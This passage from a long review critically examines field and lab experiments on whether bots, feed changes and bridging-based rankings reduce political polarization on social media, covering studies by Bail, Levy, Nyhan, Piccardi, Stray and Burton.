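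In the first study, the bots always gave to the other group. The recipients favored their own side less than the bots' teammates did. The teammates did not imitate the bots. They gave the bots less than they gave human teammates and rated them as less fair (3.10 versus 3.48 on a five-point scale). Igwe and Durrheim conclude that the bots reinforced favoritism within their own group, but the study had no groups without bots, so the gap between the two sides could have come entirely from the recipients becoming more generous.

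The second study included groups without bots for comparison. Its bots used a machine-learning model to predict which members of the other group would return a gift, and gave to their own side when it predicted that nobody would. About 70% of their tokens still went to the other group. Favoritism fell over the 15 rounds compared with the groups without bots. The bots' teammates no longer withheld tokens from them, but did not copy their giving to the other group. When only one group had bots, most of the reduction in favoritism came from the other group, whose members were receiving the gifts.

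## Field experiments that showed people messages from the other side

While the bots in the network games changed whom people dealt with, other researchers have used bots and altered feeds to change what people read. Participants in these experiments saw the other side's messages but rarely exchanged any with the people who wrote them, so bridging in this section means exposure. The best-known of these experiments is a Twitter study led by the American sociologist Christopher Bail, which tested whether such exposure can backfire.

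### A month of the other party's tweets

For the study by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in October 2017, all of whom visited Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers asked them to agree or disagree with ten policy statements and combined the answers into a score on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

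A week later, the researchers offered a random group of these people $11 to follow a bot for a month. Republicans got a bot that retweeted liberals, and Democrats got one that retweeted conservatives. Each bot retweeted 24 messages a day from a list of 4,176 accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups. Participants knew that the account was a bot and how often it would post, but not what it would post.

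People can follow an account without reading it, so the researchers offered up to $18 more for weekly surveys with questions about the bots' tweets. The bots also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each survey. Half the followers could identify the animal.

At the end of the month, participants answered the policy questions again. The analysis covers 542 Republicans and 697 Democrats. Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points further to the right than those who had not (p = 0.008). Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points further to the left than those who had not, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

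The Republican shift was 0.11 standard deviations, about half the conventional size of a small effect, though Bail and colleagues call it substantial. It is roughly equivalent to every Republican moving one step to the right on one question of a ten-question survey.

The researchers had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backfire than liberals. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the Republican shift. The two parties' shifts differ in size by 0.10 points, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that difference, so it is borderline significant. The results are also compatible with a small backfire in both parties.

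### Why the effect seems to grow with attention

The 0.12 points are an intention-to-treat effect, and only 57.2% of the Republicans with an offer followed the bot. The complier effect is therefore

0.12 / 0.572 ≈ 0.21

Bail and colleagues report 0.19. The small difference probably comes from rounding and from the personal characteristics their statistical model accounts for. They also give estimates for people who answered some of the weekly questions correctly and for the 53 people who answered all of them correctly. The estimate for the second group, 0.60 points, is the study's largest.

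| Republicans who received the offer | Number | Share | 0.12 divided by the share | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 316 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Followed the bot all month | 181 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answered some questions correctly | 121 | 38% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Answered all questions correctly | 53 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The effect's apparent growth with attention is about what dividing the same 0.12 by smaller and smaller shares would produce, whether or not attention matters. The Democrats' estimates grow in the same way, from 0.02 to 0.14 points, while their p-values stay at about 0.45.

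The figure of 0.60 also assumes, implausibly, that the bot had no effect on the 128 Republicans who followed it but missed some of the questions. If the bot affected them too, the calculation adds their shift to that of the other 53. A shift of about 0.2 points among all 181 followers would fit the overall result just as well.

### What else could explain the shift

The experiment measured policy positions, not hostility. A Republican could become more conservative on taxes while feeling no worse about Democrats, so the result does not show that exposure increases hostility. The messages came from politicians and other prominent people, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues suggest that some of the backfire might come from dislike of elites.

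The researchers could not identify the mechanism. Participants who followed a bot saw up to 24 extra political messages a day, and the researchers could not rule out that more political messages of any kind would have had the same effect. The liberal bot may also have shown Republicans more messages from women and from racial and ethnic minorities, and the Republicans may have reacted to that.

A third group, following a bot with non-political tweets, would have helped to separate these explanations. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a later field experiment that had such a group. Between August and December 2024, researchers encouraged some young adults to follow five progressive-minded video creators, and others to follow creators who almost never discuss politics. Those encouraged to follow the progressive creators moved toward the messages, adopting more liberal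 policy positions. However, the experiment did not single out conservatives, so it does not directly test backfire.

Bail offered other explanations in a 2018 interview with the radio station CAI. One was that conservatives value tradition and so resist change, while liberals value engaging with other ideas. Another was that Republicans may have taken cues from their party's politicians, who had moved sharply to the right over the previous decades. He also said that people who see an extreme post may take its author for a typical member of the other side. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

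Payment also matters because it brought the bot's tweets to people who would normally have avoided them. Twitter users often avoid such accounts, and *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, which reports a set of field experiments with bots, found that this blocking contributes to political sorting on the platform. Messages that people are paid to receive may have quite different effects from messages they choose to see.

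### Subscribing to the other side's news

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested exposure that people were free to refuse and were not paid to accept. Levy recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook advertisements in early 2018. At the end of a survey, Levy offered a random third of them one-click subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as HuffPost and The New York Times. Another third received the same offer for up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and a control group received no offer. About half of the people offered subscriptions accepted at least one, and Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

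About two months later, 17,635 of the participants answered a second survey. People who were offered the other side's news scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization than people who were offered their own side's. The estimated reduction among those who subscribed was 0.06 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties was 0.58 points narrower for everyone offered the other side's news and 0.96 points narrower for subscribers, although the thermometer result alone is only weakly significant. The 0.58-point difference is about one year's change in the American trend.

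The change came from warmer attitudes toward the opposing party. The largest effect was on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned some of the other side's arguments, which made its positions easier to understand, but didn't find those arguments important enough to change their own views.

The liberal and conservative offers shifted an index of political opinions by only 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy found no sign that people moved away from the politics of the outlets they received. This result is the closest comparison with Bail's because both experiments measured political views. Levy's sample was about 14 times larger, so Levy would very likely have detected an average shift of the size Bail found.

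Both results can be correct. Levy points out that opposing opinion leaders may upset people more than opposing news outlets do. Bail's participants were also paid, answered weekly surveys and agreed to turn off Twitter's algorithmic timeline so that they would see the tweets. Conservatives who get angry at MSNBC would probably not have subscribed to it in Levy's experiment, but they might have followed a liberal bot for money. Levy's estimate therefore seems a better guide to the effects of an optional feature, and Bail's to the effects of a platform showing opposing messages to people who do not want them.

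Fewer than half of the participants in Levy's experiment took the final survey, and people in the control group were more likely to take it than people who were offered news. Dropout was similar whether people were offered the other side's news or their own side's, so the comparison between those two groups is fairly reliable. But we cannot tell from that comparison whether the other side's news reduced hostility or a person's own side's news increased it. Comparisons with the control group favor the first explanation, though after allowing for dropout, Levy could not rule out an effect of zero.

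Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from the other side's outlets than from their own side's, even when they subscribed to both. This was the largest reason for the gap in what people saw, ahead of their reluctance to subscribe to opposing outlets. A bot or button that only connects people to an opposing source may therefore produce much less exposure than its designers expect. Levy estimates that a feed with equal shares of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 points, about seven years of the trend. This assumes that people would keep using Facebook as before, but there was some evidence that offering them opposing news made them use it less.

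A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. Guess and colleagues (2021) paid people to make HuffPost or Fox News their browser's home page and to subscribe to the matching Facebook pages, according to *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, 2021). Participants' feelings toward the parties did not change significantly, but their trust in the mainstream media fell, and the effect was still detectable up to a year later.

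Less political content may be an easier place to start. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, by Peterson and Kagalwala, reports three survey experiments that showed people neutral or non-political stories from news outlets they associated with the other party. The participants became less hostile toward those outlets. The stories corrected an inaccurate stereotype of what the outlets publish, which is close to the mechanism Allport proposed.

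### Fewer posts from one's own side

A platform can also widen exposure by showing people less of what they already agree with. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that academics and employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, ran during the 2020 presidential election. Meta could not block publication of the results. From September 24 to December 23, the researchers showed a random half of 23,377 consenting American users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning.

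Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because most of the replacements came from sources that leaned neither way. Exposure to uncivil posts also fell slightly.

The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less political knowledge. None of the 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

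The Facebook experiment is strong evidence against the view that a more mixed feed would quickly reduce polarization. It is weaker evidence about backfire, because it added little political material from the other side. People in the control group saw 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from opposing sources. People with the altered feed saw 255, about 71 of them from opposing sources. Politics makes up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees, so perhaps one or two of the 16 extra opposing posts a day were political, whereas Bail's bots added as many as 24 a day.

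People also resisted the change a little, becoming more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts that remained and less likely to engage with each opposing post. Nyhan and colleagues add that Facebook is a small part of most people's information and that views are especially hard to change during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. An increase might have polarized people, even though the reduction did not depolarize them. Other experiments test a different change, reordering feeds by the tone or broad appeal of posts.

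### Recommending opponents and borrowing their feeds

The remaining experiments of this kind were smaller and tried to make people curious about their opponents. For *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (2018), Gillani, Yuan and colleagues built a web application that showed Twitter users a map of politically active accounts, and asked them to find themselves on it. They invited 1,273 people in the summer of 2017, and 93 took part. One group saw a gray map and a score for the political diversity of their connections. A second saw the same map colored by political leaning. A third saw the colored map and up to five suggested accounts with opposing views.

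Seven of the 35 people in the third group followed at least one suggestion. One week later, the diversity of the accounts this group followed had risen by 0.002 more than in the group with the gray map, from a starting average of about 0.46. The difference had disappeared by the following week. None of the three groups changed significantly compared with 81 similar users whom the researchers had never contacted.

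People who received suggestions also became slightly less willing to talk to someone with different politics, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.08). Only 53 people answered the survey both before and after, and the researchers tested several questions, so this could easily be chance. Some people objected to the purpose of the invitation, including one who wrote back that "any kind of discussion with the left is a total waste of time".

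The much larger 2016 trial of more varied suggestions on Twitter also found little uptake. Judging by its title, a more recent field experiment, *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), found that nudging people who followed sources of misinformation did not change whom they followed. Suggestions alone seem to be a weak way to create ties across political lines.

Saveski and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the map, built a browser extension that let people see Twitter as a political opponent would. Each time a user pressed a button, the extension replaced their feed with a reconstruction of the feed of one randomly chosen account from a set of 200 real accounts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The 1,611 participants, 91% of whom leaned left, loaded an average of about three feeds each.

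People spent 29% longer, or about 27 seconds more, on feeds from the other side than on feeds from their own. They were also 37% more likely to click on or respond to a tweet. On scales from 0 to 100, their interest in a conversation with the feed's owner was 16.4 points higher, but their agreement that they could understand why some people held the views in the feed was 11.2 points lower.

That last result compares how well people think they understand their opponents with how well they think they understand their allies. A difference would exist before anyone saw a feed, so the result is not a backfire. The experiment did not measure hostility. Its participants had also chosen to install a tool for seeing the other side, so they were probably already very interested in talking to opponents.

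Before the first feed loaded, a random half of the participants saw an extra sentence asking them to think of a disagreement with a friend if they saw something they disagreed with. Among people browsing an opposing feed, those who had seen this sentence reported understanding its views 7.9 points better. A platform could easily add such a sentence. However, its effect across all feeds was not significant, and the researchers tested the opposing feeds separately after noticing the difference in their graphs. The result needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

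### Bots that agree first and then change their minds

In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020), Yang, Qureshi and Zaman tried to avoid backfire by having a bot win people's trust. They searched Twitter for users who had posted anti-immigration phrases and randomly assigned them to three bots that posed as white men in London, with invented names and profiles. Each bot followed its assigned users and liked one tweet from each. The 1,336 users who followed back, and whose accounts remained available, became the subjects. Nobody told them that the accounts were bots or that they were in an experiment.

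After a period of neutral posts, one bot argued for immigration once a day for three months. A second bot posted against immigration in the first month, expressed doubts in the second and argued for immigration in the third, a method the researchers call pacing and leading. The control bot posted nothing. For a random half of the subjects, the two active bots also liked up to one of the person's tweets a day, which the researchers call contact. The researchers measured the share of subjects' tweets that contained the word "illegals", a hostile term for immigrants. The rates below are based on the published counts.

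| Tweets containing "illegals" per 10,000 | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the bots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 28 | 21 | 34 | 15 |
| Arguing | 15 | 23 | 25 | 42 | 26 |
| Arguing, with likes | 20 | 37 | 39 | 59 | 33 |
| Agreeing first | 18 | 31 | 29 | 56 | 30 |
| Agreeing first, with likes | 16 | 28 | 16 | 41 | 27 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that agreeing first works best when the bot also likes people's posts. The second month's results support this, since that group used the word at by far the lowest rate of the four groups with active bots. But the group used the word more often than the control group did in the third month, when the bot openly favored immigration, and again after the bots stopped. Over the whole experiment, the most successful bot did not clearly do better than a bot that stayed silent.

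The comparison with the control group is weak. Only 107 people followed the control bot throughout, and they posted the word 42 times in the second month, so a few prolific users could have changed the rate considerably. Users also chose whether to follow a bot, and the share who did ranged from 15% for the control bot to 24% for the arguing bot.

Likes were assigned at random, so people who received them can be compared with people who did not. Arguing with likes appears to have backfired, but much of the difference existed beforehand. That group used the word about 50% more often than the group without likes in the second month, and about 30% more often before the arguing began. Before the treatment, the groups with likes also posted only about half as many tweets as the groups without them, which is a surprising imbalance for a random split.

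People using one word less often have not necessarily changed their opinion. To gain trust, the bot had also first posted anti-immigrant messages for a month. It tweeted, for example, that sex attacks in a German city had risen after Muslim migration.

### How far the backfire finding has held

The idea of a backfire effect was already in some doubt when Bail's study appeared. Many earlier studies had tested how people respond to corrections of false beliefs, and Bail and colleagues note that two attempts to reproduce a backfire effect from corrections had failed. According to Saveski and colleagues, Guess and Coppock (2020) showed people opposing views in a series of survey experiments and found no backfire. Spitz and colleagues (2021) found some backfire when the opposing views came from experts, which increased polarization on the issue. Views from celebrities made no difference to participants'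 willingness to change their opinions.

Later research has not consistently supported Bail's suggestion that Republicans are more reactive either. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a survey experiment that showed people social media posts with supportive or opposing comments underneath. Opposing comments made Democrats angrier than they made Republicans, and less curious and reflective. The comments disagreed with the post, not necessarily with the reader, so the two experiments are only loosely comparable.

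A podcast summary on the website of Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Bail is a professor, still makes the broad claim that people who see opposing views become more polarized. Its example is a Democrat, but the Democrats' shift in the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a mathematical study, proposes a mechanism for Bail's result in which contact between opposing camps pushes them apart. Its model treats both sides alike, so it cannot explain why only Republicans clearly moved. The study also describes the evidence from field experiments as mixed, as does *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, which contrasts Bail's result with Levy's.

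Nobody appears to have repeated the Twitter experiment directly, so its finding has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Larger experiments since then suggest that backfire is uncommon when people choose what they see or when a feed changes only modestly. Frequent messages from opposing politicians, sent to people who would not otherwise read them, could still produce it. A repeat of Bail's study could test this with a second bot that tweets about nonpolitical topics, and with questions about feelings toward the other party as well as policy.

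## Field experiments that reordered social media feeds

Bail's bots and Levy's subscriptions added messages to what people read. Other researchers have changed which posts appear near the top of a feed. In most of these experiments, bridging means exposure, so people see more constructive posts or fewer hostile ones. A few define it as agreement and favor posts that both parties approve of.

### Changing a feed without the platform's help

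Nyhan and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to alter Facebook feeds, but a browser extension lets researchers reorder feeds without the platform's cooperation. When someone opens X, the browser requests a batch of posts from the company's servers. The extension intercepts the reply and sends the posts' text to the researchers' server, where a language model or a smaller classifier scores each post. The server returns a new order, and the browser displays the reordered posts like any other feed.

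Scoring posts takes time, and a slow feed could annoy people enough to change their survey answers. Researchers usually address this by delaying everyone's feed equally. Stray and colleagues sent the control group's posts through the same server, which returned every feed after half a second whether or not it had changed anything. They also increased the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, before any reranking began, so that a sudden lag would not lead people to remove the extension.

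The method works only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Researchers also can't search all of the platform's posts, so they can only rearrange the ones it has already sent or add posts they have collected elsewhere.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used the method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. About one in ten posts in participants' feeds met this threshold.

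The 1,256 participants were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each took part for ten days, and the first three were a baseline with no changes. In one experiment, the extension pushed all hostile posts far down the feed. In another, it added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that matched the person's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

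| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

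Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth after the experiment with about three years of the American trend. Both changes are only just significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for moving posts down and −4.79 to −0.17 for adding them. But the two experiments support each other, since chance would not often produce opposite shifts in the predicted directions. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

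The two effects are about the same size, which is odd because one change removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the other added only about 4. Participants saw 158 posts a day on average, of which about 17 were hostile, and the changes were a 91% cut and a 23% increase. One explanation is that the added posts all came from the person's own side and attacked the other, while the posts moved down included attacks on the person's own party. Seeing those attacks may do less to lower people's opinion of opponents. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ a good deal.

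Neither experiment was designed to show people more posts from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by a third and found no effect on polarization. The contrast between their result and these two experiments suggests that what people write about their opponents matters more than which side the writer is on. This is only a plausible reading, because the platforms and the length of the experiments also differed.

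The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth only once after the treatment ended, on the next day, so they could not tell whether the effect would fade as quickly as the effects of the brief treatments that Holliday and colleagues reviewed.

### Did people use X less?

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, posts written, or rates of liking and resharing when users saw a calmer feed. They conclude that any effect is probably small.

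A loss of engagement that a company would consider serious could easily have gone undetected, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a change of two to two and a half points on the thermometer, not a change in resharing. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These rates were about 16% and 38% lower. In the other experiment, people with extra hostile posts reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. All of these differences are in the direction one would expect if hostility drives engagement.

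### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray and colleagues, was much larger. It began as a competition in which judges chose three of the feed rankings that researchers proposed, and the team added two of its own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. Two sevenths of participants kept their ordinary feeds, and one seventh got each of the five new rankings.

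The two rankings that the team added use the Perspective API, a set of text classifiers from Google. Uprank Bridging orders posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for hostile language:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six constructive scores. P is the average of the scores for divisive rhetoric (fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation). T is the average of the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. For example, a well-argued but angry post with B = 0.6, P = 0.4 and T = 0.2 scores 0.3, so it ranks below a bland post with B = 0.4, P = 0 and T = 0, which scores 0.4. Uprank Bridging alone would rank the angry post first.

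The other three rankings add new posts to the feed. Add News inserts stories on topics the person has seen before, drawn from 95 news outlets, half of them moderate and a quarter from each side. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict a party stereotype, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model predicts both parties will value.

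The table gives each ranking's effect in standard deviations. A negative number in the first column means less polarization. The user experience index combines questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. A dagger marks results with p < 0.05.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Trust in people generally |
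|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.097† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.078 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | +0.062† |

Trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Five other outcomes did not change significantly: well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, and knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not help people tell real headlines from altered ones. Short surveys within the feed also found no effects, though few people answered them.

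### How firm the pooled result is

The main test compares everyone who had an altered feed with everyone who had an ordinary one. The team registered this plan in advance, which prevents it from picking the most flattering comparison afterward. Because the test pools all the altered feeds, it can show that changes designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average, but not that any particular design works.

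The pooled fall in the polarization index is significant, but the 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap has a p-value of about 0.06. People became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about 0.03 standard deviations each, and neither change is significant on its own. So about half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points of Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.1 points measure only the rise in warmth toward the other party. The comparable rise in the study by Stray and colleagues is probably less than one point.

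The researchers also registered ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which the fall in user experience would meet but the fall in polarization would not. The evidence that the altered feeds made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

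The two significant arms may not be better than the other three. If all five rankings really lowered the index by 0.027, each arm would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.018. One or two significant arms would then be expected, and the experiment found two. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging.

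Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 in the one before the election and 3,739 in the one before the January inauguration. Dropout was balanced between altered and ordinary feeds, but the participants were unusual from the start, since fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people screened ended up in the sample. The team suspects that many removed the extension because they were confused about when they would be paid.

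The treatment was also weak, because participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people kept X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, partly because the researchers had asked them to use it daily and only on the web. An altered feed that also covered people's phones could have larger effects, as Stray and colleagues expect, but it could also annoy people more.

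The experiment lasted six months, but the final survey came only about four months after the two Perspective rankings began and three months after the others. That is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but it is weaker support for the team's statement that the effects of a changed algorithm are permanent, because nobody surveyed participants after their feeds returned to normal.

### Time on the platforms and a worse experience

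The changes in active time, in minutes a day compared with the control group, were as follows. Again, a dagger marks p < 0.05.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
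| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† |
| Reported as pooled | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 |

Stray and colleagues emphasize the increase in time spent on X, which they report as 0.32 minutes a day. Participants averaged about three minutes a day there, so this would be a rise of about a tenth. The researchers take this as evidence that X's own ranking does not maximize even the time people spend there.

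The pooled row probably does not describe all five rankings, however. It matches the study's separate results for the two Perspective rankings almost exactly, while the simple average of the five effects on X is only 0.13 minutes. The Perspective rankings began about a month before the others, so the statistical model's comparison may come almost entirely from them. Some rankings did increase time on X, but Diverse Approval, the one closest to ranking by cross-party approval, reduced it by half a minute, or about a sixth. It was also the only ranking that significantly reduced total time on the three platforms, and people with this feed liked, shared and commented less.

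The team could not explain why time spent rose on X and fell elsewhere. It suggests several possible reasons for the worse user experience: the rankings had little testing with users, news about opponents may be depressing, and posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones people wanted to see. Unfamiliar accounts are not a sufficient explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from accounts people did not follow, and its effect on user experience was close to zero. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline.

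### Civil tone is not cross-party approval

Of the five rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, only Diverse Approval directly attempted the bridging-based ranking that Ovadya proposes. Its effect on polarization was the smallest of the five, at 0.011 standard deviations, and was not significant, so the challenge does not show that bridging-based ranking works. The rankings with significant effects promoted constructive language while demoting outrage, or added balanced news.

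This is not evidence that ranking by approval fails. The 95% confidence interval for Diverse Approval runs from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of about 0.024, so it includes effects as large as those of the two successful arms. The experiment was also a rough test of the idea. No Republicans or Democrats voted on the posts. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average member of each party would find a post. A post's score was the lower of the two ratings:

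score = min(rating for Democrats, rating for Republicans)

Posts needed a score of at least 3 to appear. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings, so it is unclear whether real members of both parties would have liked these posts.

Diverse Approval had practical problems too. It began on October 5, but did not start on Facebook until October 21, about a week before the pre-election survey. Until then, a bug also stopped it from working for people who visited X at its old twitter.com address. The team changed the rules for choosing posts several times during the experiment. But Add News started on the same dates and had the largest effect, so the late start cannot fully explain Diverse Approval's smaller effect.

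Uprank Bridging is also weak evidence about approval because it scores only tone. It had no significant effect until the designers added the penalty for hostile language. The two Perspective rankings do not differ significantly, but the pattern fits the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed the amount of hostility without promoting anything constructive and still found effects.

### Ranking by real votes

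A laboratory experiment comes closer to Ovadya's idea because it used the votes of real liberals and conservatives. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) used artificial, very short feeds. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts that could later be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

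Another 995 people then gave their views on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and gave their views again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of choosing the three posts:

- **Random:** any three of the twelve posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes of any kind, up or down.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side, which is closest to what social media platforms do.
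- **Bridging:** the posts with the most balanced ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence:** the posts with the most upvotes from the other side plus "pass" votes from the reader's own side. The aim is to show people good arguments that their own side tends to overlook.

The researchers measured consensus on the opinion topics by how much the spread of views changed:

ΔVar = Var(views after) − Var(views before)

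A negative number means that people moved closer together. For the forecasts, the researchers measured whether the group's average guess moved closer to the truth. They drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group from one condition did better than a group from another. A result of 50% means no difference between the conditions.

| Compared with | How often bridging produced more consensus | How often intelligence ranking produced a more accurate average |
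|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random | 35% | 67% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – |

Bridging did better than personalized engagement and worse than every other method tested, including choosing three posts at random. The researchers had decided in advance to call a hypothesis partially supported if the ranking beat any one rival more than 51% of the time, a lenient standard that bridging meets. The 2026 version of *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, published at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, also describes the support as partial. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) more positively states that bridging can help to promote consensus, which is true only in comparison with personalized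 engagement.

Intelligence ranking did better, but it was far less accurate than the plain engagement feed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that intelligence ranking beat both random and engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures this holds only for personalized engagement.

People rated posts in the personalized engagement feed as the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, yet their views ended up further apart and less accurate than in any of the other four conditions. A platform that chose a ranking by these ratings and upvotes would therefore have picked the one with the worst effects on users' views.

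Each condition had only about 200 people, so the random groups of 100 overlapped heavily. The percentages describe these participants and might be quite different with another 200. The results also varied greatly by topic.

The choice of formula may explain some of bridging's poor results. A ratio measures how evenly two groups support a post, regardless of how popular it is. If 10% of liberals and 10% of conservatives upvote a post, its ratio is perfectly balanced, and it outranks a post that 70% of liberals and 55% of conservatives upvote. Diverse Approval's rule, which uses the lower of the two scores, would rank the popular post first. So would the rule on Polis, a website for public consultations, which multiplies the groups' approval rates. The popular post would score 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 and the unpopular one 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. All three rules are called bridging, but a poor result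 for one does not show that the others would also do poorly.

### Bridging can push controversial topics down

A ranking that rewards cross-party approval could also change what people read about. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule raised the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could push down links about controversial topics.

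Suppose the fairest article about abortion wins approval from 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, while an ordinary article about a rescued dog wins 80% from each. Any rule that ranks all articles by approval on one scale would put the dog story first. It would also push down almost everything about abortion, including the articles that do most to help the two sides understand each other. People would then see less argument in their feeds, and a platform might mistake this for less disagreement among its users.

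Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms wanting to keep a range of topics in the feed use a ranking that takes topic into account. For example, a platform could compare articles about abortion only with each other and decide separately how much of the feed the topic should occupy. The fairest article on abortion would then rank first in its category. But someone would have to choose the size of each category, because a formula based on approval cannot.

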